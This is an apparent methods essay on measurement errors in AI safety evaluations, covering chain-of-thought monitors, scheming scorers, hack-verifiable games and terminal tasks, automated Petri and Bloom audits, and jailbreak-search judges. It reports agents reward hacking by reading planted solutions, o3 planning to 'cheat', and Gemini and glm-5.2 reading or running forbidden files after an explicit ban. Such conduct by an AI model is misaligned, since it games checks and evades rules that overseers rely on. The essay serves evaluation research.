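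If chance produced 186 changes for every kind of hint, those changes would distort the acknowledgment rate most for hints that changed few answers. Telling a model that it had previously chosen the target answer produced 650 changes, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of them. Removing 186 unacknowledged chance changes would raise that rate to about 50%. Hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key produced 3,232 changes, so the same correction would raise their rate only from 79% to 84%. These corrections are rough because the reordering may itself have affected answers, but they suggest that part of the gap between the two hints comes from using a single reference run.

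In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points, and chose one run per question in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied growing portions of that run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Reasoning that had reached the same answer by chance would probably have a similar effect, so the comparison between runs with and without the hint is still the main evidence that the hint mattered.

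### How much a judge catches

Since nobody knows which runs the hint changed, nobody can directly measure how often a judge recognises its influence in those runs. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive limits for this figure. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint can have caused is

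R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

which is 28/40, or 70%, in the invented example. Let T be the share of all hinted answers in which the judge reports the hint's influence. The judge's recall on answers that the hint caused then lies between (T + R − 1)/R and T/R, with limits of 0 and 1.

Suppose the judge reports influence in 24 of the 40 runs, so T is 60%. If the hint caused 28 of the answers and all 24 reports fall among them, recall is 24/28, or 86%. If 12 of the reports instead fall on the 12 answers the model would have given anyway, only 12 fall among the other 28, and recall is 12/28, or 43%. More runs would make T and R more precise but would not close the gap between 43% and 86%.

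Fu and colleagues show that an existing measure of how easily a judge can monitor a model's reasoning uses the upper limit. The choice of limit can change a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on one task rose by 12 points with the upper limit but fell by 6 with the lower one.

The two limits are equal if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) comes close to this by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and hinting at a wrong answer that it is unlikely to guess. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) instead hints at the correct answer, because a judge could otherwise infer the hint's influence from the wrong answer without reading the reasoning. The model may often give the correct answer without the hint, so the experiment counts only answers that changed from the unhinted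 run.

### Clean and faulted runs of the same agents

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (October 2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one, for a total of 6,814 runs. For each faulted run, they picked one of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at random and flipped two bits in it, as a memory error might.

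On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B failed in 28.6% of faulted runs and 24.4% of clean runs, so the faults accounted for only 4.2 points, or about 15% of the failures in faulted runs. The average output was also 51% longer in faulted runs than in clean runs. Most of the extra text across the study came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit.

An average over many faults can hide a harmful one. On AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack tool-using agents, the faults on average barely changed how often attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had led to a successful attack and kept it in place for the whole test. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and in one group of tasks from 57% to 92%.

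Other results are less certain. In scenarios that tempt a model to do harm, Qwen3.6-27B took the harmful action in 33.3% of clean runs and 42.2% of faulted ones. If each rate came from 90 runs, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 9 plus or minus 14 percentage points. The other two models were slightly less harmful in faulted runs. Rubey and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of faults from ordinary variation needs more rigorous statistics.

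They also describe malformed tool calls as errors caused by the faults, but report their frequency only for faulted runs. The rate was 61% for Qwen3.8-27B, 11% for Qwen3.6-27B and 2% for Granite4.1-30B. Yet Qwen3.8-27B completed 57% of AgentDojo tasks with faults and 51% without them. It may make many malformed calls even without faults. Counting malformed calls in its clean runs could show whether it does.

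### A violation before the model had acted

A comparison between two conditions can still produce a false effect if the judge makes more mistakes in one of them. Researchers described such a case in a forum post in July 2026. They used a community version of tests by Apollo Research to study *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to comply.

Each run began with a memo telling the model that it was either under evaluation or in real use. The model then had up to 20 turns to work on a task. The researchers subtracted the rate of covert violations in runs with the evaluation memo from the rate in runs with the real-use memo, so a positive difference means that the model committed more violations when told it was in real use. OpenAI's o1 had a difference of +0.40, the largest in the project.

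The researchers were about to build on this result when they read the transcripts. Some scenarios started with a file called `ranking.json` containing only an empty list. The model typically just read files on its first turn. The scorer checked `ranking.json` after that turn, found the required items missing and recorded a covert violation. One violation marked the whole run, regardless of what the model did later. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false positives. After the researchers corrected the scorer, o1's difference fell to 0.00, and they withdrew the finding. No statistically significant sign of scheming remained in their results.

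The researchers could have exposed the error by running the scorer on the scenario's files before starting any model. It would have reported a violation in files that no model had touched, which would have shown that the mistake was in the scorer or the scenario. This check takes little effort and is a simple version of testing a judge on runs where the agent does nothing.

Comparing evaluation with real use could not replace this check, because both conditions started with the same empty file. If the false violations had been equally common in both, they would have cancelled out. They must have been more common when o1 believed it was in real use, perhaps because it more often read the file before writing to it.

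Scoring the starting state would not catch every false positive. In a separate project, a colleague found that every model had a scheming rate of 1.00 in an email-sorting scenario because the scorer treated any reordering of the emails as covert. The scorer would have passed the starting state, since no emails had been reordered yet. To expose this error, the colleague needed a run in which a model reordered the emails openly.

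### A response that the detector missed

The same researchers also found the opposite error. In one condition, a model kept its own goal but learned that someone was about to deploy a harmful AI system alongside it. The detector looked for covert action, such as sabotaging the other system, and found it in only 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, so the model seemed largely indifferent to the harm.

The researchers then built a classifier that read each transcript and labelled the response as covert, open or absent. In an open response, the model might include a warning in its report and recommend not deploying the system. The detector rates below are calculated from the published differences between the two methods.

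| Model | Runs | Covert action, by the detector | Any response, by the classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% |

Claude Opus responded in every run, openly in 88% of them and covertly in the other 12%. The detector measured the rate of covert action accurately, but the researchers used that rate to judge whether the model responded at all. They almost dropped Minimax-M3 from the study because the detector found so little.

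A baseline would not have caught this error. The starting state contains no response, so the detector would correctly have found nothing. The researchers also ran a neutral condition, in which the model's goal was safe and the other system was harmless. In that condition, the detector and the classifier gave the same rate for Claude Opus. Subtracting a baseline can remove false alarms, but it can't add back open responses that the detector missed. Finding those requires a run in which someone already knows that the model responded openly.

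The researchers tested the classifier on only 35 transcripts, none of which they had used to develop it. The classifier matched every label, but one person assigned all the labels, so the test doesn't show how often another person would have disagreed. Only 11 of the transcripts contained no response, and a classifier that wrongly found a response in a quarter of such cases would still get all 11 right about 4% of the time. An error rate that high would make the percentages less exact, but it could not explain the 88-point difference for Claude Opus.

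## Tests in which one component plants the failure and records it

In some tests, the same software creates the opportunity for a failure and logs whether the agent took it. For example, an evaluator might hide the answer to a puzzle in a file and have the file system log when the agent opens it. This log records something the agent did, whereas a fault injector's log records what the evaluator did. An entry appears only if the agent opens the file, so the evaluator can use the log to distinguish between runs, even though relying on it seems to break the principle that the mechanism causing a failure should not be the only evidence for it. How much an entry proves depends on whether the evaluator wants to conclude that the agent read the file, used its contents, or knowingly broke a rule.

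### How a hack-verifiable environment works

*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, from May 2026, builds such tests out of text-based games. It describes a game as an environment E = (O, A_E, T, R), where O is the set of observations the agent can receive, A_E is the set of moves, T gives the next observation after each move, and R is the reward for success. A *wrapper* stands between the agent and the game and adds further actions, A_W. The agent can then choose from

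A_HV = A_E ∪ A_W

The reward stays the same. The designer also specifies a set H of shortcuts, or *hacks*. Each hack h is a function with h(obs, a) = 1 exactly when action a, taken at observation obs, triggers it. Every action passes through the wrapper, so the wrapper can calculate h each time without a person or model reading the transcript.

In the released version, the added actions are commands for a mock file system, and there are four kinds of shortcut:

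- *Hidden solution.* A file contains the answer, such as the secret word in the word-guessing game Wordle.
- *Logical bug.* The agent can read the game's source code, which contains a flaw. In Wordle, the flawed game accepts words that are too short and fills in the missing letters from the secret word.
- *Prompt reading.* In a two-player game, a file contains both players' private instructions.
- *Prompt editing.* Anything the agent writes to a certain file appears in what its opponent sees on each turn.

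### How often agents took the shortcuts

The researchers tested 12 models in 21 game environments, 13 for one player and 8 for two. Each model played five sequences of three games in each environment, with memory of the earlier games in the sequence. The *hack rate* is the share of sequences in which the model triggered at least one flag, so the rate for single games could be lower. The mean hack rate across models and shortcuts was 17.2%.

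| Shortcut | What triggers the flag | Mean hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Logical bug | Making a move that exploits the flaw | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Prompt reading | Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Prompt editing | Writing into the opponent's input | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

A model's rate of using one shortcut poorly predicted its rate of using another. Grok-4.1-fast read the hidden solution more often than any other model but never edited an opponent's prompt. The individual rates are also imprecise because each model has only 25 sequences, five for each of the five games with logical bugs. The 28% for gpt-5.4 is 7 of 25, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 49%.

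Logical bugs have the highest rate, but they are the easiest shortcut to trigger by accident. A model can submit a four-letter word in Wordle by mistake, or put a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi because it has lost track of the disks. Two models, gpt-5.4-mini and gemma-4-31b-it, triggered logical bugs in 40% and 36% of sequences and never used any other shortcut. Either deliberate exploitation or clumsy play could produce this pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that a weaker model may trigger a bug inadvertently. A reference run in which the game has the same flaw but the agent can't see the source code would show how often models trigger the bug by accident.

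### The terminal version

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 tasks in which an agent works at a command line. It adds a folder called `admin` containing each task's real solution and the tests that would grade it. File-system watchers log every access to these files, and the grading script reads the log after the agent finishes. The watchers start when the agent's environment is built, so an agent with enough permissions might be able to disable them. The games use a mock file system, which doesn't give an agent this opportunity.

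Roth and colleagues ran five models with the ordinary task prompt and with four added instructions. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
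| glm-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| kimi-k3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| claude-opus-5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Agents accessed the files in 359 of 2,183 runs (16.4%), but this total combines runs with very different instructions. The rate was 36% without any instruction and 4% when the prompt named the forbidden folder. Gemini made 14 of the 18 accesses in that last condition, and glm-5.2 made the other four.

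Roth and colleagues say that Gemini hacked more after the general warning than without it. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about −3 to +27 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance. It is much clearer that the warning did not reduce Gemini's rate the way it reduced the other models' rates.

They also ran the four models other than Gemini on two older tests. The models hacked 78–100% of the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* and at most 2% of the problems in *EvilGenie*. Of the four, glm-5.2 had the highest rate on the terminal tasks and the lowest on the impossible ones. Whether a model will open a leaked file is therefore poor evidence of whether it will write code to satisfy a false test.

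Roth and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete" because every flag corresponds to a real access, but agents may find shortcuts that nobody planted. They conclude that their rates are a lower bound on the true rate of reward hacking. This follows only if every access counts as reward hacking. If some agents opened a file innocently, the measured rate could be too high, even if other hacks went unnoticed.

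The agent may access a planted file without seeing its contents. For example, a command that searches every file in the working directory for a word would open the planted files too. The log would correctly record the access, but the evaluator would have to look at the command and its output to find out what the agent learned.

### From reading to using

An agent can open a solution file and still solve the task without using it. The planted solutions in both hack-verifiable benchmarks are correct, so a correct answer after opening the file is weak evidence of copying. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that reading the hidden solution was reliably associated with more wins, which suggests that agents often used it. The gain was less consistent for the other shortcuts, and some models found a shortcut but failed to win with it.

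Planting a *wrong* answer would give much better evidence about a single run. Suppose a task asks for the number of words in a collection of documents. The correct number is 79,586, but the planted file gives 81,204. In 100 invented runs, the results are as follows:

| Submitted answer | Agent opened the file | Agent did not open it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 81,204 (planted) | 18 | 0 |
| 79,586 (correct) | 9 | 45 |
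| Something else | 3 | 25 |

According to the log, agents read the file in 30% of runs. Their answers show that they copied the planted number in at least 18% of runs, since there is almost no other way to arrive at it. The nine agents that opened the file and gave the correct number may have ignored it, or compared it with their own count and rejected it. Checking an answer against a leaked one also counts as using it, so agents used the file in at least 18% of runs.

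Submitting a planted answer is stronger evidence that an agent used it if the answer is wrong. Suppose half of the agents that open the file use the planted answer, and the rest still solve the task 60% of the time. If the planted answer is correct and every agent that uses it succeeds, a correct submission has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, in favour of use. It raises the probability of use from 50% to only 63%. Now suppose the planted answer is wrong, 80% of the agents that use it submit it unchanged, and one in a thousand of the others reaches the same number by chance. Submitting that number has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.001, or 800, and raises the probability of use from 50% to 99.9%.

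The false answer has to be plausible, but not one that an honest mistake would produce. An evaluator who planted a count that left out the documents' titles might wrongly flag agents that just forgot to count the titles. Running the same task without the file would show how often agents give the false answer anyway.

The same method works for information that helps an agent but isn't the answer. In one game from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, two players must agree on how to split $2. Gemini read its opponent's private instructions, learned that the opponent needed only $0.50 for a bus fare, and offered exactly that. But a player might offer $0.50 without having read the instructions. If they had given the fare as $0.37, an offer of $0.37 would have been hard to explain unless Gemini had read them.

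The wrapper plants the false answer and records it, but the evidence that the agent used that answer is the agent's submission, which the task's ordinary grader already collects. Anyone can compare the planted number with the submitted one.

### Knowingly breaking a rule

An agent labeled as "reward hacking" in these games may not have known it was cheating, because it is often unclear whether there was a rule to break. The single-player prompt tells the agent to use the file commands to interact with the user's files and adds that these operations don't count as turns. It doesn't prohibit reading other files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* explains that this ambiguity is deliberate, because real instructions are also incomplete.

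The two-player prompt requires agents to follow the rules of the game, but it also mentions summaries of earlier matches that may be somewhere under a folder called `past_games`. The files with the private instructions are under the same folder, so an agent looking for the summaries could come across them. The researchers concede that an agent may open files out of curiosity and that it is not always possible to tell what it intended.

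The terminal tasks have a similar gap. Roth and colleagues describe the note in the `admin` folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the published text contains only a statement that the folder holds solutions and tests, and an explanation of what they are for. An agent that read the files under the ordinary prompt therefore broke no written rule. Under the general warning, half of the runs in which the agent accessed the folder had their first access in the first quarter of the run, when the agent might just have been looking around.

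Both *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and the terminal study publish parts of the agents' reasoning. Some passages are direct evidence that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote that it could "cheat" by ignoring the rules for a while. Other passages suggest that the agent saw the files as a legitimate resource. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned to read the rules of Wordle and check the file system for hints, as though both were part of the same preparation. In another Wordle game, Gemini decided against the short-word trick because it broke the rules, then investigated where the game stored the secret word. It evidently did not consider this a violation, although the researchers did. These are selected examples, so they show that knowing violations occur but not what share of the 17.2% they make up.

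The researchers also argue that agents repeat their hacks. They had three models play sequences of ten Wordle games and found that a model that had read the solution once almost always read it again. This repetition is good evidence that the reading wasn't accidental. But it does little to distinguish an agent that knows the file is off limits from one that thinks it is allowed to read it, because both have reason to return to a file that helped them win.

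When the game prompt told models to avoid hacks and unintended behaviour, hack rates fell but did not reach zero. The terminal study found a much larger drop for most models as the instructions became more specific. Many of the agents that read the files when no instruction forbade it would apparently have obeyed a ban, so their reads are weak evidence that they are willing to break rules. Reads that continued after an explicit ban are much stronger evidence.

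Even then, some logged actions need interpretation. In one run under the ban on reading `admin`, Gemini copied an input file from the folder into its own work, which is a plain violation. In another, glm-5.2 had already run the solution and test scripts when it reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them. Running them still defeated the purpose of the ban.

What an agent tells the user also matters. With no added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a full reference solution and matched its own program to it. It then told the user what it had read and offered to redo the task without the file. The log entry would have been the same if it had copied the solution and said nothing.

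Some researchers define the failure without reference to intention. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) registered an *act-based* definition before its analysis. A run counts as a failure if the agent hard-codes an answer or modifies the test files, even if the solution submitted after modifying the tests is correct. A model reads the final code, a separate check looks for changed test files, and a report from either is enough. This gives consistent verdicts, but the resulting rate measures how often agents commit these acts, whatever their intention.

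### Models that write the scenario and score it

A wrapper applies fixed rules to exact events, whereas in automated audits language models write the scenario, play everyone the agent deals with, and score what happens. These audits can test behaviour such as flattery or deception, for which nobody can write an exact flag, but they rely on a model's judgement both to plant the failure and to record it.

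Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this kind. An evaluator writes a short instruction, for example to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the system disables its oversight. An *auditor* model turns this into a scenario, plays the user and invents the results of tool calls made by the *target*, the system under test. A *judge* model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation.

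The auditor has far more influence than an ordinary fault injector because it writes nearly everything the target reads, and it can cause the behaviour being tested too directly. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, some targets raised the matter with the user and waited. The auditor then asked leading questions about whether any authorities should know. A target that contacted the authorities after this might only have been following a suggestion, but a judge that checked only whether it made a report would count it as acting on its own initiative.

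The original auditor could write the beginning of the target's reply, a technique called *prefilling*. The record then shows the auditor's words as the target's, which is as bad as letting a fault injector write the agent's messages. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*, the reference guide to version 3, prefilling is now off by default, though mainly because many current models don't allow it. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* also disables it, and fixes the target's instructions and tools in advance so that the auditor doesn't control them.

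According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge receives the list of qualities to score and the complete transcript, with numbered messages it can cite. It therefore sees the auditor's tactics, which it needs to do to tell prompted behaviour from unprompted behaviour. It also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario, and the guide advises checking these scores before trusting the others.

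*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri explores many. It has four stages, in which a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios to elicit it, plays them out with the target, and scores the transcripts. In the published benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 carried out all four. Each conversation ended when the model playing the user had elicited the behaviour or run out of turns. In the sabotage benchmark, the judge was also told the target's secret task and that the transcript came from Bloom. This helped it recognise subtle sabotage but might also have biased it towards finding some.

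Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents the current version, which lets the evaluator choose different models for writing the scenarios, auditing and judging. But the same description of the behaviour still guides all three, and the step that writes the scenarios also writes the scoring criteria. In one example from the guide, about a model's tendency to favour itself when it should be neutral, the judge must count any preference for itself as bias, whatever the justification. If the target's own entry really is the best, an honest choice will count as bias, even if a different model is the judge.

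Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI company. This removes one conflict of interest, but users still choose the models. An example command in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an extension that runs targets inside real coding software, uses Claude Opus 4.6 as both target and judge, which is an obvious source of shared errors.

### How well the scores matched human labels

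The original Petri report compared its judges with each other instead of with human labels. Anthropic used five models as both auditor and judge, in all 25 combinations. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misalignment than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were mostly similar to theirs. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. These comparisons can reveal bias and inconsistency but can't show how often all five judges were wrong together. Anthropic recommends reading a representative sample of transcripts to calibrate the judge.

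Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors and three judges, and made the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Several models scored lower for taking drastic action without being asked. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the temptations, which now came later and among more ordinary material. Part of the drop may therefore be due to targets not noticing the temptations rather than behaving better.

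Making an audit more realistic does not always change its results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and measured how similarly people and Bloom's judge models ranked them. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions using mistakes these two models made, which they acknowledge probably raised both correlations.

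A rank correlation doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low. This matters because Bloom's main measure is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. If a judge added two points to every human score from 1 to 8, the ranking would stay the same, but every transcript that deserved a 5 or 6 would count as a case of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, middle and high scores, and found that Opus agreed with people most consistently at the two ends. This is reassuring for clear cases, but the test averaged only about three transcripts per behaviour, too few to estimate the judge's error rate for any one behaviour.

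They also tested the whole pipeline on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have given a known trait. They made ten, each by adding a system prompt with instructions to behave in a certain way. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered. Neither the auditor nor the judge could see the added prompt. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the unaltered model.

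Hiding the prompt and including the unaltered model make this a much better test than scoring the altered models alone. However, Gupta and colleagues gave the altered models the same description of the trait that they gave to Bloom, so the test shows that Bloom can recognise a trait that matches its description. A trait that arises in ordinary training may be subtler or take a form that the description leaves out.

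The auditor also affects the result. For one trait, a tendency to become increasingly peppy during a conversation, the average scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by about six points with most auditors but only one point with GPT-5. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring out the behaviour, even if the judge scored every transcript correctly.

### When one component may do both jobs

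It is acceptable for one component to plant the failure and record it when the logged act is itself the failure. For example, if the instructions forbid reading `admin`, a reliable access log is the best evidence of whether the agent read it. Asking a model to judge the transcript instead would only add errors.

The log still has to be accurate, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The evaluator can check accuracy by opening the planted file, then running commands that should not open it. Running a broad file search and executing a planted script would also show which indirect accesses the log records. Unless the agent's instructions include the rule against accessing the file, the evaluator should report a rate of access, not a rate of violations. For logical bugs, the evaluator also needs to know how often agents trigger them unknowingly.

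A claim that the agent used something needs evidence from its later work, and a claim that it knew something needs evidence of what it had been told and how it responded. The wrapper can help to collect both kinds of evidence, for example by planting a false answer or storing the exact instructions.

A model that both plants a failure and scores it needs more caution, because the same misunderstanding of the behaviour can affect both the scenario and the score. Using one auditing model for both may be reasonable in a first search, where people read whatever it finds. If the behaviour's rate will be published, the transcript should mark which words the auditing model wrote, and people should label a sample of conversations for the behaviour without seeing that model's scores. The sample should include conversations that the auditing model scored as not showing the behaviour.

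## Choosing failures with the detector that then scores them

Evaluators who search for failures may generate thousands of outputs and keep only those that a detector flags. If they then report the same detector's verdicts as the result, every output they kept will count as a failure, whether or not it is one. This is *circular selection*, in which the detector both chooses the cases and supplies the evidence about them. Suppose the booking agent completes 1,000 runs without making a false assurance, but a judge wrongly flags one in 20 of them. If an evaluator keeps those 50 runs and gives them to the same judge again, the judge will report a false assurance in all 50.

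### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists face this problem because a brain scan contains far more measurements than anyone can study closely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging typically measures activity in about 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called *voxels*. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to something, then analyse only those. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned of *double dipping*, or using the same data for both selection and analysis, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). This distorts the results unless the reported statistic would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect.

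They demonstrated this with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they selected voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated the whole procedure, they got equivalent results.

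The random numbers contained no information about objects or judgements, but some voxels happened to differ between conditions in the same way in the odd and even runs, and the selection favoured those voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, so the circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect. Accuracy for the kind of judgement fell to chance, so the circular analysis had produced that effect from noise.

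Strict statistics during selection do not solve the problem. In 100 simulations, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to C or D. The researchers located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels tested. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The result was significant at the 5% level in 20 simulations, instead of the expected five or so, because voxels in which noise raised the response to A were more likely to be selected.

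The usual remedy is to select with one set of data and analyse another. Researchers can also select by something unrelated to the result, such as anatomy. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims were wrong. They also pointed out that circularity makes results look better, which gives authors and editors little reason to look for it.

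### When the detector is part of the ground truth

Medical researchers have a related problem when they measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test. They compare the test with a reference diagnosis, but sometimes the test has contributed to that diagnosis. The resulting error is called *incorporation bias*. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of whether X-rays and CT scans could detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from a child's brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if a neurosurgeon decided to operate on it, but the surgeons had undoubtedly looked at the scans before deciding.

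The size of the bias depends on how often the test and the reference make the same mistakes. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (Karch, Koch and colleagues, 2016) simulated a test for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that only an autopsy can confirm with certainty. Doctors diagnose living patients from a set of criteria, one of which can be a positive result on the test itself.

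In the scenario the researchers considered most realistic, 4,500 of 5,000 patients did not have the disease. The test was wrongly positive for 1,350 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. The criteria wrongly diagnosed 450 of the same patients, and 400 of those had also tested positive. A study that used the criteria as its reference would count these 400 false positives as correct, so the false positive rate would appear about 5 percentage points too low. Across all 378 scenarios, the error reached 20 points.

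Evidence from published studies is weaker. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies of diagnostic tests, 24 of which had included the test in the reference. They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was 1.4 times as high in the 24 studies as in the others, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with no effect. A bias that raises both recall and the false positive rate may also hardly change the ratio.

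Scoring an AI judge against a panel that includes it introduces incorporation bias. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 30% of outputs, with unrelated errors, and the majority verdict serves as ground truth. A judge disagrees with the majority only when the other two both disagree with it, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). Its error rate would therefore appear to be 21% instead of 30%. Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix this. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) examined a common way of combining several imperfect tests into one reference. They found that the combination is not guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test unless every component has no false positives and the combined reference errs independently of the test under study.

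Using only the most trustworthy reference can introduce the opposite bias. In the simulation by Karch and colleagues, doctors were more likely to order an autopsy when the test was positive or disagreed with the other criteria. Autopsies therefore covered 54% of the test's false positives but only 21% of its true negatives. A study limited to patients with an autopsy would estimate a false positive rate of 53% instead of the true 30%, even though every autopsy result was correct. The same bias can occur when people label only the outputs that a judge has flagged.

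### How a 2% error rate becomes a 64% success rate

Repeated attempts can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose an evaluator searches for harmful outputs by making 50 attempts at each of many harmful requests. The evaluator counts a request as a success if a judge flags any of the 50 outputs. None of the attempts really succeeds, but the judge has a false positive rate of 2%. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it flags none of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The evaluator will report success on the rest:

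1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

With no real successes at all, the reported rate depends only on how long the evaluator keeps trying.

| Attempts per request | Requests reported as successes |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

Comparing two search methods would be just as misleading. A method that makes 50 attempts would seem more than three times as effective as one that makes ten, even if neither ever worked.

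Errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly in practice. If the judge wrongly flagged a fifth of the outputs on a tenth of the requests and none on the rest, the average would still be 2%, but the evaluator would report success on only about 10% of requests. A search that steers towards outputs the judge scores highly can also make the problem worse than the table suggests, because the judge's false positive rate on those outputs may be well above the 2% measured on ordinary ones.

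A second judge is an effective check if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's. Suppose the evaluator gives it one flagged output from each of the 64 successful requests in every 100. With the same 2% false positive rate, it would confirm about 1.3 of them. If the two judges' errors have correlation r, the formula for correlated judges implies that the second wrongly flags a share p + r(1 − p) of the harmless outputs that the first flagged, where p is the false positive rate.

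| Correlation between errors | False successes confirmed, out of 64 |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 1 | 64 |

Even if the two judges' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the second judge confirms ten times as many false successes as it would if their errors were unrelated.

The search must also not use the second judge. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, each attempt has a 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged by both. An evaluator that keeps trying until both judges flag the same output would therefore get false successes on 2% of requests with 50 attempts each, and on 98% with 10,000.

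Another option is to generate a new output from each successful prompt and score it with the original judge. This follows the remedy from brain imaging, which keeps the method of analysis and changes the data. If the 64 flags were due to luck, the judge would flag only about 1.3 of the new outputs on average. But if the judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of refusal as compliance, it will make the same mistake again.

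Testing on new outputs can also miss a real failure. A prompt that draws out harmful instructions once in 50 attempts will probably not do so on the next try, but someone who can make 50 attempts could still obtain them. To find out whether *any* attempt succeeded, the evaluator needs a different judge to score the original outputs.

### How safety judges perform on the outputs of a search

Developers often validate safety judges on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless answers, where the judges tend to agree well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports how several judges performed on outputs from attack searches. The researchers ran five search methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge scored the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 outputs that it had flagged as harmful.

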